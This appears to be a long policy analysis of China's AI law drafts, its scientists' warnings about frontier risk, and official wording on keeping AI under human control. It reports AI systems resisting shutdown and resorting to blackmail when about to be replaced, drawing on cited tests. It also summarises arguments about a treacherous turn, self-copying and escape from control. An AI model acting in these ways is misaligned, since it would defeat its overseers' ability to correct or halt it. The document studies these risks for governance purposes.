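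(Article 36 also gives the rights to the user where no contract decides the matter, and Article 24 lets developers train on copyrighted works without permission or payment, within limits. A law on these lines would have settled both of the copyright questions that the Supreme People's Court left open in 2026.)

Jurists still discuss legal personhood for AI, but in more modest terms. At a Beijing conference in late 2026, Pan Weijiang, dean of law at Beihang University, argued that a legal subject need not be human or intelligent, because the concept exists to settle who is responsible for what. Most of this is compatible with Guo's position, but Pan called personhood for AI premature. He recommended treating AI as an object for now and basing legislation on product liability and grades of risk, according to Cao Jingrui (2026), in *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* ("How Can the Rule of Law Safeguard AI Development?").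 Nobody drafting a general AI law seems to need an answer to the personhood question, which is still open in theory.

### What the drafters offered other countries

Zhang and colleagues wrote a chapter of four articles on international cooperation. Under Article 78, China takes part in making international AI rules, guards against AI safety risks and fulfils its responsibility as a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Article 79 allows countermeasures against countries that discriminate against Chinese AI companies. The other two articles provide for aid to developing countries and cooperation against crime, including terrorists' use of AI.

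Nothing in the chapter would oblige China to share test results, warn other states about an accident or admit inspectors. A domestic statute is an odd place for such promises, so their absence is weak evidence of what the drafters would accept in a treaty. The domestic duties may matter more, because a government can't promise to tell other states about serious AI incidents if companies don't report them at home. Under Articles 43, 54 and 77, officials would receive incident reports, risk assessments and safety tests that they could later share.

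### The drafts of 2026

Chen Kun, lead author of the Nanjing draft, designed it as one of four laws. The "basic law" would state principles, and separate statutes would cover risk, innovation and the state's own use of AI. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the banned uses, which include terrorism, harm to national security, manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. The high-risk category covers sensitive fields, such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, and activities that could cause systemic risk through, among other things, their capacity for mass dissemination, automated decision-making or "social mobilization".

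Some of the list would apply to a frontier model, but it seems to reflect a regulator's worries about social order more than a safety researcher's worries about machines. A ban on uses also depends on somebody using the system for a forbidden purpose, and in a loss of control there may be no such person. Chen's planned statute on risk would be the natural place to deal with that.

The Zhejiang team cut its draft from 174 articles to 99 in five rounds of revision over nearly half a year, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* ("Zhejiang University Releases Its Expert Draft AI Law", 2026). Scholars told Caixin, a business news outlet, that the draft protects users while addressing companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* ("Zhejiang University's Proposed AI Law Is Out", 2026) introduces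 the draft with questions about training on illustrators' work, wrong answers from chatbots and evidence for victims of deepfakes. In the Red Star interview, the jurist Sun Xiaoxia suggested that AI risk may come from a mismatch between, roughly, a system's abilities, its intelligence and its task, and that restriction alone is not the answer. This is a sensible way to think about a chatbot giving medical advice, but it is less helpful for a system that goes beyond the task people give it.

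Drafters seem to have moved away from requiring developers to get permission before launch. The CASS draft of 2023 included permits, while the Zhejiang team later raised concerns about pre-launch procedures. Different people wrote each draft, so this may not be a real trend. But it would fit the politics of the period, when the State Council was eager for AI to spread through the economy.

### Should there be a general law at all?

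By 2025 even Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of the most detailed proposal, was defending the government's decision to wait. In two newspaper essays she argued that lawmakers should first add AI clauses to laws they were already revising, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law for assisted driving, and write "small, fast, and targeted" rules. She still wanted a comprehensive law eventually, which was consistent with her draft.

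Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at CASS, made the fullest case for narrow rules in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Put Encouraging Innovation and Supporting Development First", 2026). Zhi argued that AI differs so much from one industry to another that a law covering everything would tend to contain only empty principles. In Zhi's view, rules for each field are more precise, and court cases and local experiments give the legislature material for a later general law. Zhi would have the legislature pass that law once it understands how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well the existing rules work.

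But the first two conditions may never hold for long. A legislature that waits until it understands how AI develops will be waiting for a technology that changes every few months. Narrow rules also tend to follow products that people can already see, such as cars, deepfakes and chatbots, so they can easily leave out a model still inside a laboratory. Lawmakers could, however, write a narrow statute on frontier models alone. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years were mostly data, liability and removing obstacles to industry, although they included giving safety assessment and algorithm filing a firmer legal basis than departmental rules.

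Two articles in state media in April 2026 went further than Zhi. One said conditions were "not ripe" for unified legislation, and the other said a systematic AI law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. The Nanjing jurists' short draft could avoid this problem, because officials could change the detailed rules without amending the law. The 2024 text by Zhang and colleagues also leaves room for change, since it would let regulators adjust the risk grades as technology changed and run supervised pilots with lighter liability. Rigidity is therefore a good reason not to write technical thresholds into a statute, but a weaker reason to oppose a statute that assigns the power to set them.

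Dai Xin, vice-dean of law at Peking University, proposed in a *Legal Daily* interview that the law identify the values and interests the whole industry must respect, and then settle who has the power to decide each kind of question and by what procedure. Assigning that power could do more for safety than another list of principles, since someone must have the authority to stop a dangerous model.

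Others wanted a general law sooner, mostly for commercial reasons. Yu Fei, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, argued at the Beijing conference that scattered and inconsistent rules raise companies' costs, and that systematic legislation would help them know what to expect. Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, came closer to arguing from risk. Li argued that AI has become a system that acts in the world, so the law should judge risk by a system's capabilities as well as by where people use it, and should provide for the identity, authorisation, record-keeping and control of AI agents. Chen Bin (2026), in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* ("Experts Discuss the Legal Problems of the AI Age"), reports that Li called for an AI Basic Law to be drawn up faster.

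Judging risk by capability is the part that matters most for frontier models, because the same model can be harmless in a homework app and dangerous when used by a hacker. But none of these jurists was asking for a law devoted to catastrophic risk. They mainly disagreed about which kind of legislation would best serve development while keeping order, and few on either side would have defended a proposal that noticeably slowed the industry.

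Cities and provinces have meanwhile begun to write their own AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* ("Local AI Laws Scout the Way", 2026), in the state-run news magazine *Liaowang*, presents these efforts as a trial run for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety/security. Hangzhou's draft law of August 2026 is meant to promote industry and has a separate chapter on open source. Huang Jiahuan's *首次将"开源开放"设为独立章节* ("Open Source Gets Its Own Chapter for the First Time", 2026) reports that the draft combines liability relief for open-source data with a graded safety assessment for open-source releases. That assessment would fill part of the gap left by the 2024 Scholars' Draft if the final law keeps it and gives it real criteria.

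### What the legislature did

The State Council wrote in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans that it was preparing a draft AI law for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. In its 2025 plan, it dropped the draft law and referred only to advancing legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plans for 2024 and 2025 had similarly loose wording about "legislative projects". Zhang read the change as a turn to a wider strategy, and the Concordia AI newsletter largely agreed with her. A simpler explanation, compatible with hers, is that the ministries had not agreed on a text.

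An AI law still had supporters in 2025. A government white paper on national security called for faster AI legislation in May, and in June members of the legislature proposed a law that would support innovation, classify risks and set up a way to assess AI's ethical effects, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

On 28 October 2025 the legislature amended the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, adding an Article 20 on AI. Under the new article, the state supports research, data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety/security oversight, according to issue 23 of AI Safety in China. This put AI risk assessment into a national law, which ranks well above the CAC's rules. But these are tasks for the government. Companies would have to wait for lower-level rules to learn what to test for or when to stop.

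Official language became firmer in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. On 11 May the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, together with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The word "comprehensive" (综合性) is significant because the state-media articles against a unified law had appeared only weeks earlier. The legislature published a more cautious plan on the same day. In it, according to Legal Daily, the legislature told the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, but left deliberation to be arranged "as circumstances warrant" (视情). AI legislation was therefore a preparatory item, with no date for a first reading.

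On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, told a news conference on the new five-year plan that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety/security standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang's agency plans the economy, so growth is likely to weigh heavily in any law or standards it helps to write. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China Will Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation", 2026) noted that the country still had no dedicated national AI law.

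## Which Chinese experts warn of frontier risk, and who disagrees?

The Chinese experts who warned of frontier risk were mostly computer scientists, and some of them began years before ChatGPT. Few of the jurists who drafted AI laws gave much space to catastrophe. Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that might outdo the human one. He was hopeful, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen" (translated in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*). Wang Yanyu (2020), who works on the history of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for a new research field on AI risk in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"). Wang doubted that ethical guidelines and company self-regulation could contain the risks of strong AI.

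### Gao Wen's paper of 2021

The early warning that outsiders cite most is *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", 2021). Huang and Gao Wen are the last two of its seven authors. Gao directed a major AI laboratory, was a dean at Peking University and had led the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, in a study session on AI. Sheehan thinks the paper was notable because of Gao's influence, since its arguments were familiar abroad.

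Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single system that can handle many kinds of intelligent task. Gao and his co-authors accept that people can control the first version. But an AGI could then design the rules for its own development, perhaps much more efficiently than people could, and each version would help build a better one. The authors think the critical point comes when computers can design intelligence by themselves, because people will then no longer be doing the design work and may not understand the result.

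They also explain why testing might not catch the problem. A weak system does what people tell it, but a system that has surpassed people in every ability might stop obeying, a possibility known as the "treacherous turn". They compare people and AI to a principal and an agent, such as an owner and a manager, except that the AI can work out a different strategy for each situation. Good behaviour in early tests is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour later. They conclude that if an intelligence explosion comes, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic", and that people have to prepare countermeasures.

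"Inevitably" is stronger than the argument supports. The paper says earlier that nobody knows whether an AGI's decisions would harm human interests. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but treating catastrophe as the default also requires showing that a self-improving system is likely to have goals incompatible with human survival. The paper also ties the danger to machine consciousness, which seems unnecessary, because a program could evade its operators without being conscious.

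Their countermeasures for the research stage include making models easier to interpret and standardising how developers design, train and secure them. Because a system's values are too complex to read from its code, they would set explicit rules for its actions and have a separate monitor interrupt any action that breaks them. For the application stage, they propose choosing the system's motives in advance, teaching it human values, cooperating with other countries and training more specialists.

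Some of the paper's proposals conflict. It proposes building AGI on "meta-learning", so that it learns how to learn, but also says AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. Logogram points out that the paper calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instil human values, then calls the same task extremely difficult a paragraph later. The paper is weak as an engineering plan and matters more as evidence that scientists close to the leadership could publish this argument in 2021.

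The paper also raises the jurists' old question of whether an AGI that became conscious would be a legal subject or someone's property. Guo had suggested legal personhood as a way to deal with autonomous machines, whereas Gao's team listed the unclear legal status as another source of trouble.

### What the scientists said after ChatGPT

In May 2023 several leading Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senior Chinese scientists then began to speak about the subject more often and more bluntly.

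Andrew Yao (姚期智) is probably the most influential Chinese expert warning of frontier risk. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and heads Tsinghua University's College of AI. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). He thought the machines themselves or malicious people using them could cause the destruction. Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter that year, so his earlier warnings had evidently not damaged his standing.

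Zeng Yi (曾毅), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, has signed more appeals than most. In March 2024 he said that a superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this, along with his later remark to US senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. MIRI is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so it has reason to pick the strongest lines. But Zeng has made the same case in China, telling a commentator for *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, in February 2026 that safety should come first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts in English, and the editors added that the views were not necessarily theirs.

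Xue Lan (薛澜), the State Council adviser from Tsinghua, talks more about institutions than about extinction. On the panel with Sanders he called existing agreements on AI "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". But he, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, co-wrote a May 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Tsinghua SPPM's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* ("Professor Xue Lan Joins 25 Experts in a Major *Science* Article", 2024) translated the article for Chinese readers. An earlier version, from October 2023, called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

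Zhou Bowen (周伯文), who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", which holds that an AI system's safety and capability should grow equally, following a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. The law is hard to apply because nobody has a unit of safety that matches a unit of capability. Logogram counts his laboratory among the most active safety research groups in China, although one of its flagship "safe by design" models, SafeWork-R1, seems to have come out of a fairly standard training process.

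Huang, by contrast, chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which has produced little safety research. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted that anyone would manage it.

Some foreigners suspect that such statements are meant for them. Logogram finds this unlikely because most of the speeches were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad. It is more plausible that some scientists want to look farsighted, and budgets and staff are a better test of this than speeches.

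### What the International Dialogues asked for

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The names of signatories and attendees below come mainly from IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

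| Meeting | Main requests | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI signed |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | The same four signed, with Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance and others |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurance by developers, research on verification | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, Fu, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI and others signed |
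| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe | Yao and Fu signed; Xue and Zhou Bowen attended |
| London, April 2026 | Testing before release, limits on access to dangerous abilities, screening of DNA orders | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin took part |

Fu Ying (傅莹), a former vice minister of foreign affairs, gives the list some diplomatic weight. The list also includes senior people from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and ByteDance, but IDAIS lists nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba among the signatories of the first three statements.

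The Beijing text is the most quoted. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help, or act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Other red lines cover deceiving its creators, helping people design weapons of mass destruction and carrying out cyberattacks. The rule on copying is strict because it forbids the ability as well as the act, so a developer would have to show that a model couldn't copy itself. The rule on power is much looser, since inspectors could easily disagree about what "unduly" means. IDAIS reports that senior Chinese officials who met the scientists the next day "expressed enthusiasm", but that is the organisers' account, and expressing enthusiasm commits officials to very little.

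By 2025 the scientists were relying less on thought experiments. In Shanghai they cited test results and declared that some AI systems had already shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

The London statement is longer and mostly concerns people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* ("Bengio, Yao and Zhang: Preventing Society-Wide Harm from AI-Driven Attacks", 2026) reproduces it in Chinese and English. The signatories expected groups with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, with biological misuse following more slowly. They asked governments and developers to agree on ability thresholds that would trigger testing and, if necessary, delay a release. They wanted this agreement to be a "legal compact", not only a set of voluntary promises. The statement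 also includes loss of control among the broader risks ahead.

These requests would cost Chinese companies more than the earlier ones. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and the signatories singled out such releases because a developer can't take them back. They wanted developers to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of these models. (The two versions don't quite match. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.)

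### What the China AI Safety and Development Association can do

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several of the same Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues reconstruct what followed. Chinese panellists at a BAAI conference in June 2024 welcomed the idea of a national institute. After a Party plenum called for AI safety supervision that July, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai bid for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the name of a Chinese research network. The China AI Safety and Development Association finally made its debut in February 2025, at an event beside the AI summit in Paris. (MIRI gives its founding date as June 2025, which is when Singer and colleagues published their study.)

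The Association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, while the English name puts it second. "Network" is also more accurate than "Association", since the body links existing organizations, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes under the industry ministry. One of the two institutes, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent industry. The Association's listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

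The Association can speak for China in discussions with foreign safety institutes and advise the government. It gives its experts a platform outside the United Nations, where China usually prefers to negotiate. But unlike the British institute, it doesn't appear set up to test models itself, and it has imposed no safety requirements on Chinese developers. Several members run their own tests, which vary in quality. The Association's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible, though the Association's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

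A foreign institute that wants to compare test methods can now contact the Association, but a Chinese company doesn't need the Association's permission to release a risky model. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier risk but governments have the power to act. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu leads, and so has seen that gap firsthand.

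In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC, the main regulator, organises. According to AI Safety in China, they proposed shared early warning and emergency protocols under which countries would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying a model once they had identified a catastrophic risk. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

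### The case for worrying about something else first

According to Sheehan, Gao Wen described AGI as a distant possibility at the Shanghai conference where Yao spoke of elimination. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2021 paper, since someone can believe a technology would be catastrophic by default and still a long way off. But the timeline affects policy, because a government can fund some research and wait if AGI is decades away, but has to start the slow work of building test centres and passing laws at once if it is a few years away.

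Researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential think tank under the industry ministry and a member of the Association, applied this thinking in a 58-page report published on 24 November 2025. It ranks AI risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they are and how mature the underlying technology is. The table is based on the summary in AI Safety in China.

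| Priority | Harm | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Current systems already show the risk | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries |
| Medium to low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | AGI that becomes self-aware or escapes control |
| Low | Limited, or not yet a threat to the physical world | Not specified | Some uses still at proof of concept | AI applications in emerging fields |

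CAICT therefore accepts that loss of control could happen and would be extremely harmful, but ranks it below a chatbot leaking data. This ranking depends heavily on the method. Suppose a data leak is certain to happen and does one unit of harm, while a loss of control has a one in ten thousand chance of happening and would do a million units. Multiplying harm by likelihood gives 1 for the leak and 100 for the loss of control, which reverses CAICT's order. Counting maturity separately also comes close to counting likelihood twice, because a risk from immature technology is already unlikely in the near term.

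The ranking can still be defended because CAICT was setting priorities for governance measures. A regulator who knows how to stop data leaks but not how to control an AGI may do more good by starting with the leaks. CAICT's researchers also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But some preparation takes years, so raising the priority of AGI risks only once the technology has matured might be too late.

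CAICT did test for severe risks where the technology was mature. It assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine medium-risk and two high-risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

Two months later CAICT published *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* ("AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (2025)", 2026), which makes loss of control look less remote. The report cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials, and in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs when testers were about to replace it. The situations were staged, and most of the report covers everyday problems for companies, such as false output and poisoned data. CAICT's own published tests have become narrower. Its April 2024 safety benchmark covered power-seeking and hostility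 to humanity, but the update for early 2025 covered only hallucinations, as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out. This roughly fits the medium-to-low priority CAICT gives loss of control.

Zhang Bo (张钹), a founder of AI research in China and dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, puts present harms first for a different reason. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain, and he worried about biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. He also takes the larger danger seriously, and has said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. At the time he dismissed the idea that people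 would use AI to make weapons, but the London signatories' evidence on biology has made that judgment out of date. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which has a commercial interest in present harms because it sells products for securing AI systems.

Job loss is another concern that rivals frontier risk. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, a DeepSeek researcher surnamed Chen predicted that AI could take over most human work within ten to twenty years and was "pessimistic" about its effect on society, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*.

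The objection with the most political force is that China could fall behind. Scholars and policy advisers often repeat a Party phrase that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and Shen Weixing used the same idea to defend lenient liability rules. The phrase draws on both meanings of anquan, safety and security. A country that depends on foreign AI may well be less secure, and faster development helps with that. But it doesn't make a powerful system less likely to malfunction, and it may leave less time for testing.

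### What Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie have said

In 2026 the heads of China's leading AI companies talked more openly about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that the company put AGI ahead of maximum profit and would probably keep its most advanced models open-source, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He can afford to put profit second, since he personally supplied 20 billion yuan of the more than 50 billion that DeepSeek had just raised (Guiji Guancha Pro, 2026).

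Xiao presents Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, as part of an emerging consensus, and writes that both have stressed long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Tang had already signed the Venice statement in 2024, when he was Zhipu's chief scientist. The evidence for Liang is weaker, because Xiao was arguing for talks between China and the United States and had reason to emphasise agreement, and Liang's promise to investors to pursue AGI is not in itself a warning about it. Liang's preference for open release also conflicts with what Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had supported in London three months before his remarks were reported. Under their proposal, DeepSeek would have to delay publishing any model that crossed one of the proposed thresholds.

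### Do law professors cite the scientists?

Some Chinese legal scholars draw on scientists' warnings about frontier risk, but examples are few. One is Zhou Hui, who led the CASS team behind the 2023 model law. His late 2025 journal essay, as summarised by AI Safety in China, is mainly an argument for a comprehensive AI law. In it, he cites leading AI researchers on misaligned superintelligence and proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He wanted strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse.

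This would close a gap in Article 77 of the 2024 Scholars' Draft, which attaches no consequence to an alarming test result. The conditions would be hard to set. If they required proof of imminent catastrophe, the State Council might never be able to act in time, and if they were vague, companies could fear suspension for ordinary political reasons. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars didn't even agree on whether China needed a general AI law.

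Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"), discusses how to prepare for an AI "Chernobyl". Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, argues that other researchers treat AI too much like an ordinary social risk. He proposes measures familiar from engineering: safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. But extreme risk is only one of his concerns, and he also counts energy use and "ethical debt" among the dangers to later generations.

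Philosophers have taken up the scientific literature more readily. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University in Shanghai assesses scientists' proposals for controlling superintelligence in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025), including Bengio's "scientist AI", which critics often consider too idealistic. He then led a longer study of artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which cites open letters, scientists' statements and the International AI Safety Report that Bengio leads. The study proposes an ethical contract between people and machines, with humans settling any conflicts. It is unclear why a superintelligence that could break such a contract would keep it.

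Zhang Ping, a Peking University professor who advised the Fudan team, appears in a footnote on law. She considers the risks of superintelligence pressing and singles out the questions of who pays when several AI agents together cause harm and how to build a system to prevent risks. Chinese jurists were already asking the first of these questions about robots in 2017.

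## How have official texts changed on controllability and loss of control?

The wording of official texts on who must control AI, and how, has changed a good deal since 2019. These texts commit their issuers a little more than warnings of extinction from scientists such as Andrew Yao, which don't commit any official to anything. Some of the newest wording is several years old. When Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI must always be under human control, he used a sentence that advisers to the science ministry had written in 2021.

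### From the science ministry's advisers to the Politburo

In June 2019 the science ministry's expert committee published eight governance principles for "responsible AI". The fifth is anquan kekong (安全可控), which can mean "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". The committee described this as a property of AI systems, which should become more transparent, reliable and controllable, and which people should gradually become able to audit, supervise and trace. "Controllable" here means roughly that engineers and inspectors can see what a system is doing and correct it. Under another principle, the committee asked for continuing research on the potential risks of "more advanced" AI. The principles were not legally binding and carried no penalties.

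The same committee's Ethical Norms of September 2021 were more specific. They state that people should be able to choose whether to accept an AI service and, at any time, to leave the interaction or halt the system, to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). This is still the most useful official account of the phrase because it gives developers a test they could fail, since a system that nobody can halt is not under human control. The Norms apply to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, but again nobody could be fined for ignoring them.

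In October 2023 the Chinese government put a revised version of the same sentence into its Global AI Governance Initiative, a foreign-policy statement with no force in domestic law. The revised sentence now gave developers the duty to make AI more explainable and predictable and keep it always under human control, but omitted the right to halt the machine. CAICT's 2024 report on AI risk governance summarizes the Initiative using a milder phrase from it, about steadily improving the anquan, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI technology. The summary does not mention humans keeping control.

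The Party texts that followed carried more political weight but were vaguer. In July 2024 the Third Plenum decided to "establish an AI safety supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The clause appears in the national security section, in a paragraph on public safety that also covers industrial accidents, food and medicines, and biological risks. Generative AI appears separately, in a passage on governing the internet. The leadership had therefore begun to treat AI as a possible public hazard as well as a source of online content, although it did not specify the hazard. Like other plenum decisions, this one placed no duties directly on companies.

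Xi was more specific at a Politburo study session in April 2025. He said that AI brought risks China had never faced, and called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The same three adjectives appear in the State Council's 2017 Plan. The call for emergency response is more interesting, because it implies that something may go wrong after a system is in use.

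The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, takes a more administrative approach. The Party's Central Committee issued recommendations for the plan in October 2025, asking for better AI laws, policies, rules of use and ethical standards. It also listed AI with biology, nuclear technology and space among the newer fields in which China should build up its national-security capacity. Neither passage mentions loss of control. The legislature approved the outline of the plan in March 2026. Because a five-year plan shapes what ministries work on and fund, these passages may well have led to more activity than the 2021 Norms did.

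### What Xi said in July 2026

In his speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*) repeated the list from the Politburo session almost word for word, but replaced the three old adjectives that had ended it in 2025 with the committee's sentence from 2021, in identical Chinese. Near the end, he added that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve measures to "prevent loss of control" (防范失控), a term that does not appear in the 2017 Plan.

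The longer phrase removes some of the old ambiguity about who controls the system. "Under human control" requires that some person can direct it, though that person might be an engineer or a Party official. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 of a fear that AI might escape human control and "therefore the party's". The difference between human control and Party control may not matter much to a safety researcher at first, because an official who wants the Party to stay in charge also needs a machine that somebody can switch off.

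Xi addressed the sentence about human control to all countries, as part of the second of four recommendations, and did not promise to slow AI development. In the next sentence, he asked countries to oppose the overstretching of national security in AI, presumably with American chip restrictions in mind. When he described what China itself was doing, he went back to "safe, reliable and controllable". The official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), has "safe, secure and controllable" here, which omits "reliable" and apparently translates anquan as both "safe" and "secure".

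A speech doesn't bind companies, but officials learn from it which words they can safely use. In Washington that September, Xi said AI must stay under human control, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the phrase appeared again in China's account of his November talks with Donald Trump in Shenzhen.

The strongest wording so far appeared that same month in the Party journal *Qiushi*, in an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view. *Qiushi* articles can't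 impose duties on anyone, but officials who raise the subject can now cite one.

### The three Frameworks compared

Speeches rarely explain how people might lose control of AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework has to be more specific because it matches risks with countermeasures. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

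| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Four, none on loss of control | Adds a fifth, on trusted use and preventing loss of control | Keeps the fifth and adds Xi's sentence on human control |
| Place of loss of control | A future risk, last among the ethical risks of using AI | A derivative risk, following a sudden "leap" in intelligence | A fault already seen in some models, as well as a derivative risk |
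| Weapons and cyberattack | Help for non-experts with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Terrorists may obtain weapons knowledge through a model | Agents may start cyberattacks that nobody ordered |
| Open-weight models | Open source protects the supply chain | Defects spread, and criminals can train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
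| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | Their own risk category and a nine-page annexe |
| Risk grading | Proposed in general terms | By level of intelligence, type of use and scale | By similar factors, with measures matched to the grade |
| Countermeasures to loss of control | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, "one-click control", final decisions by humans | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response |

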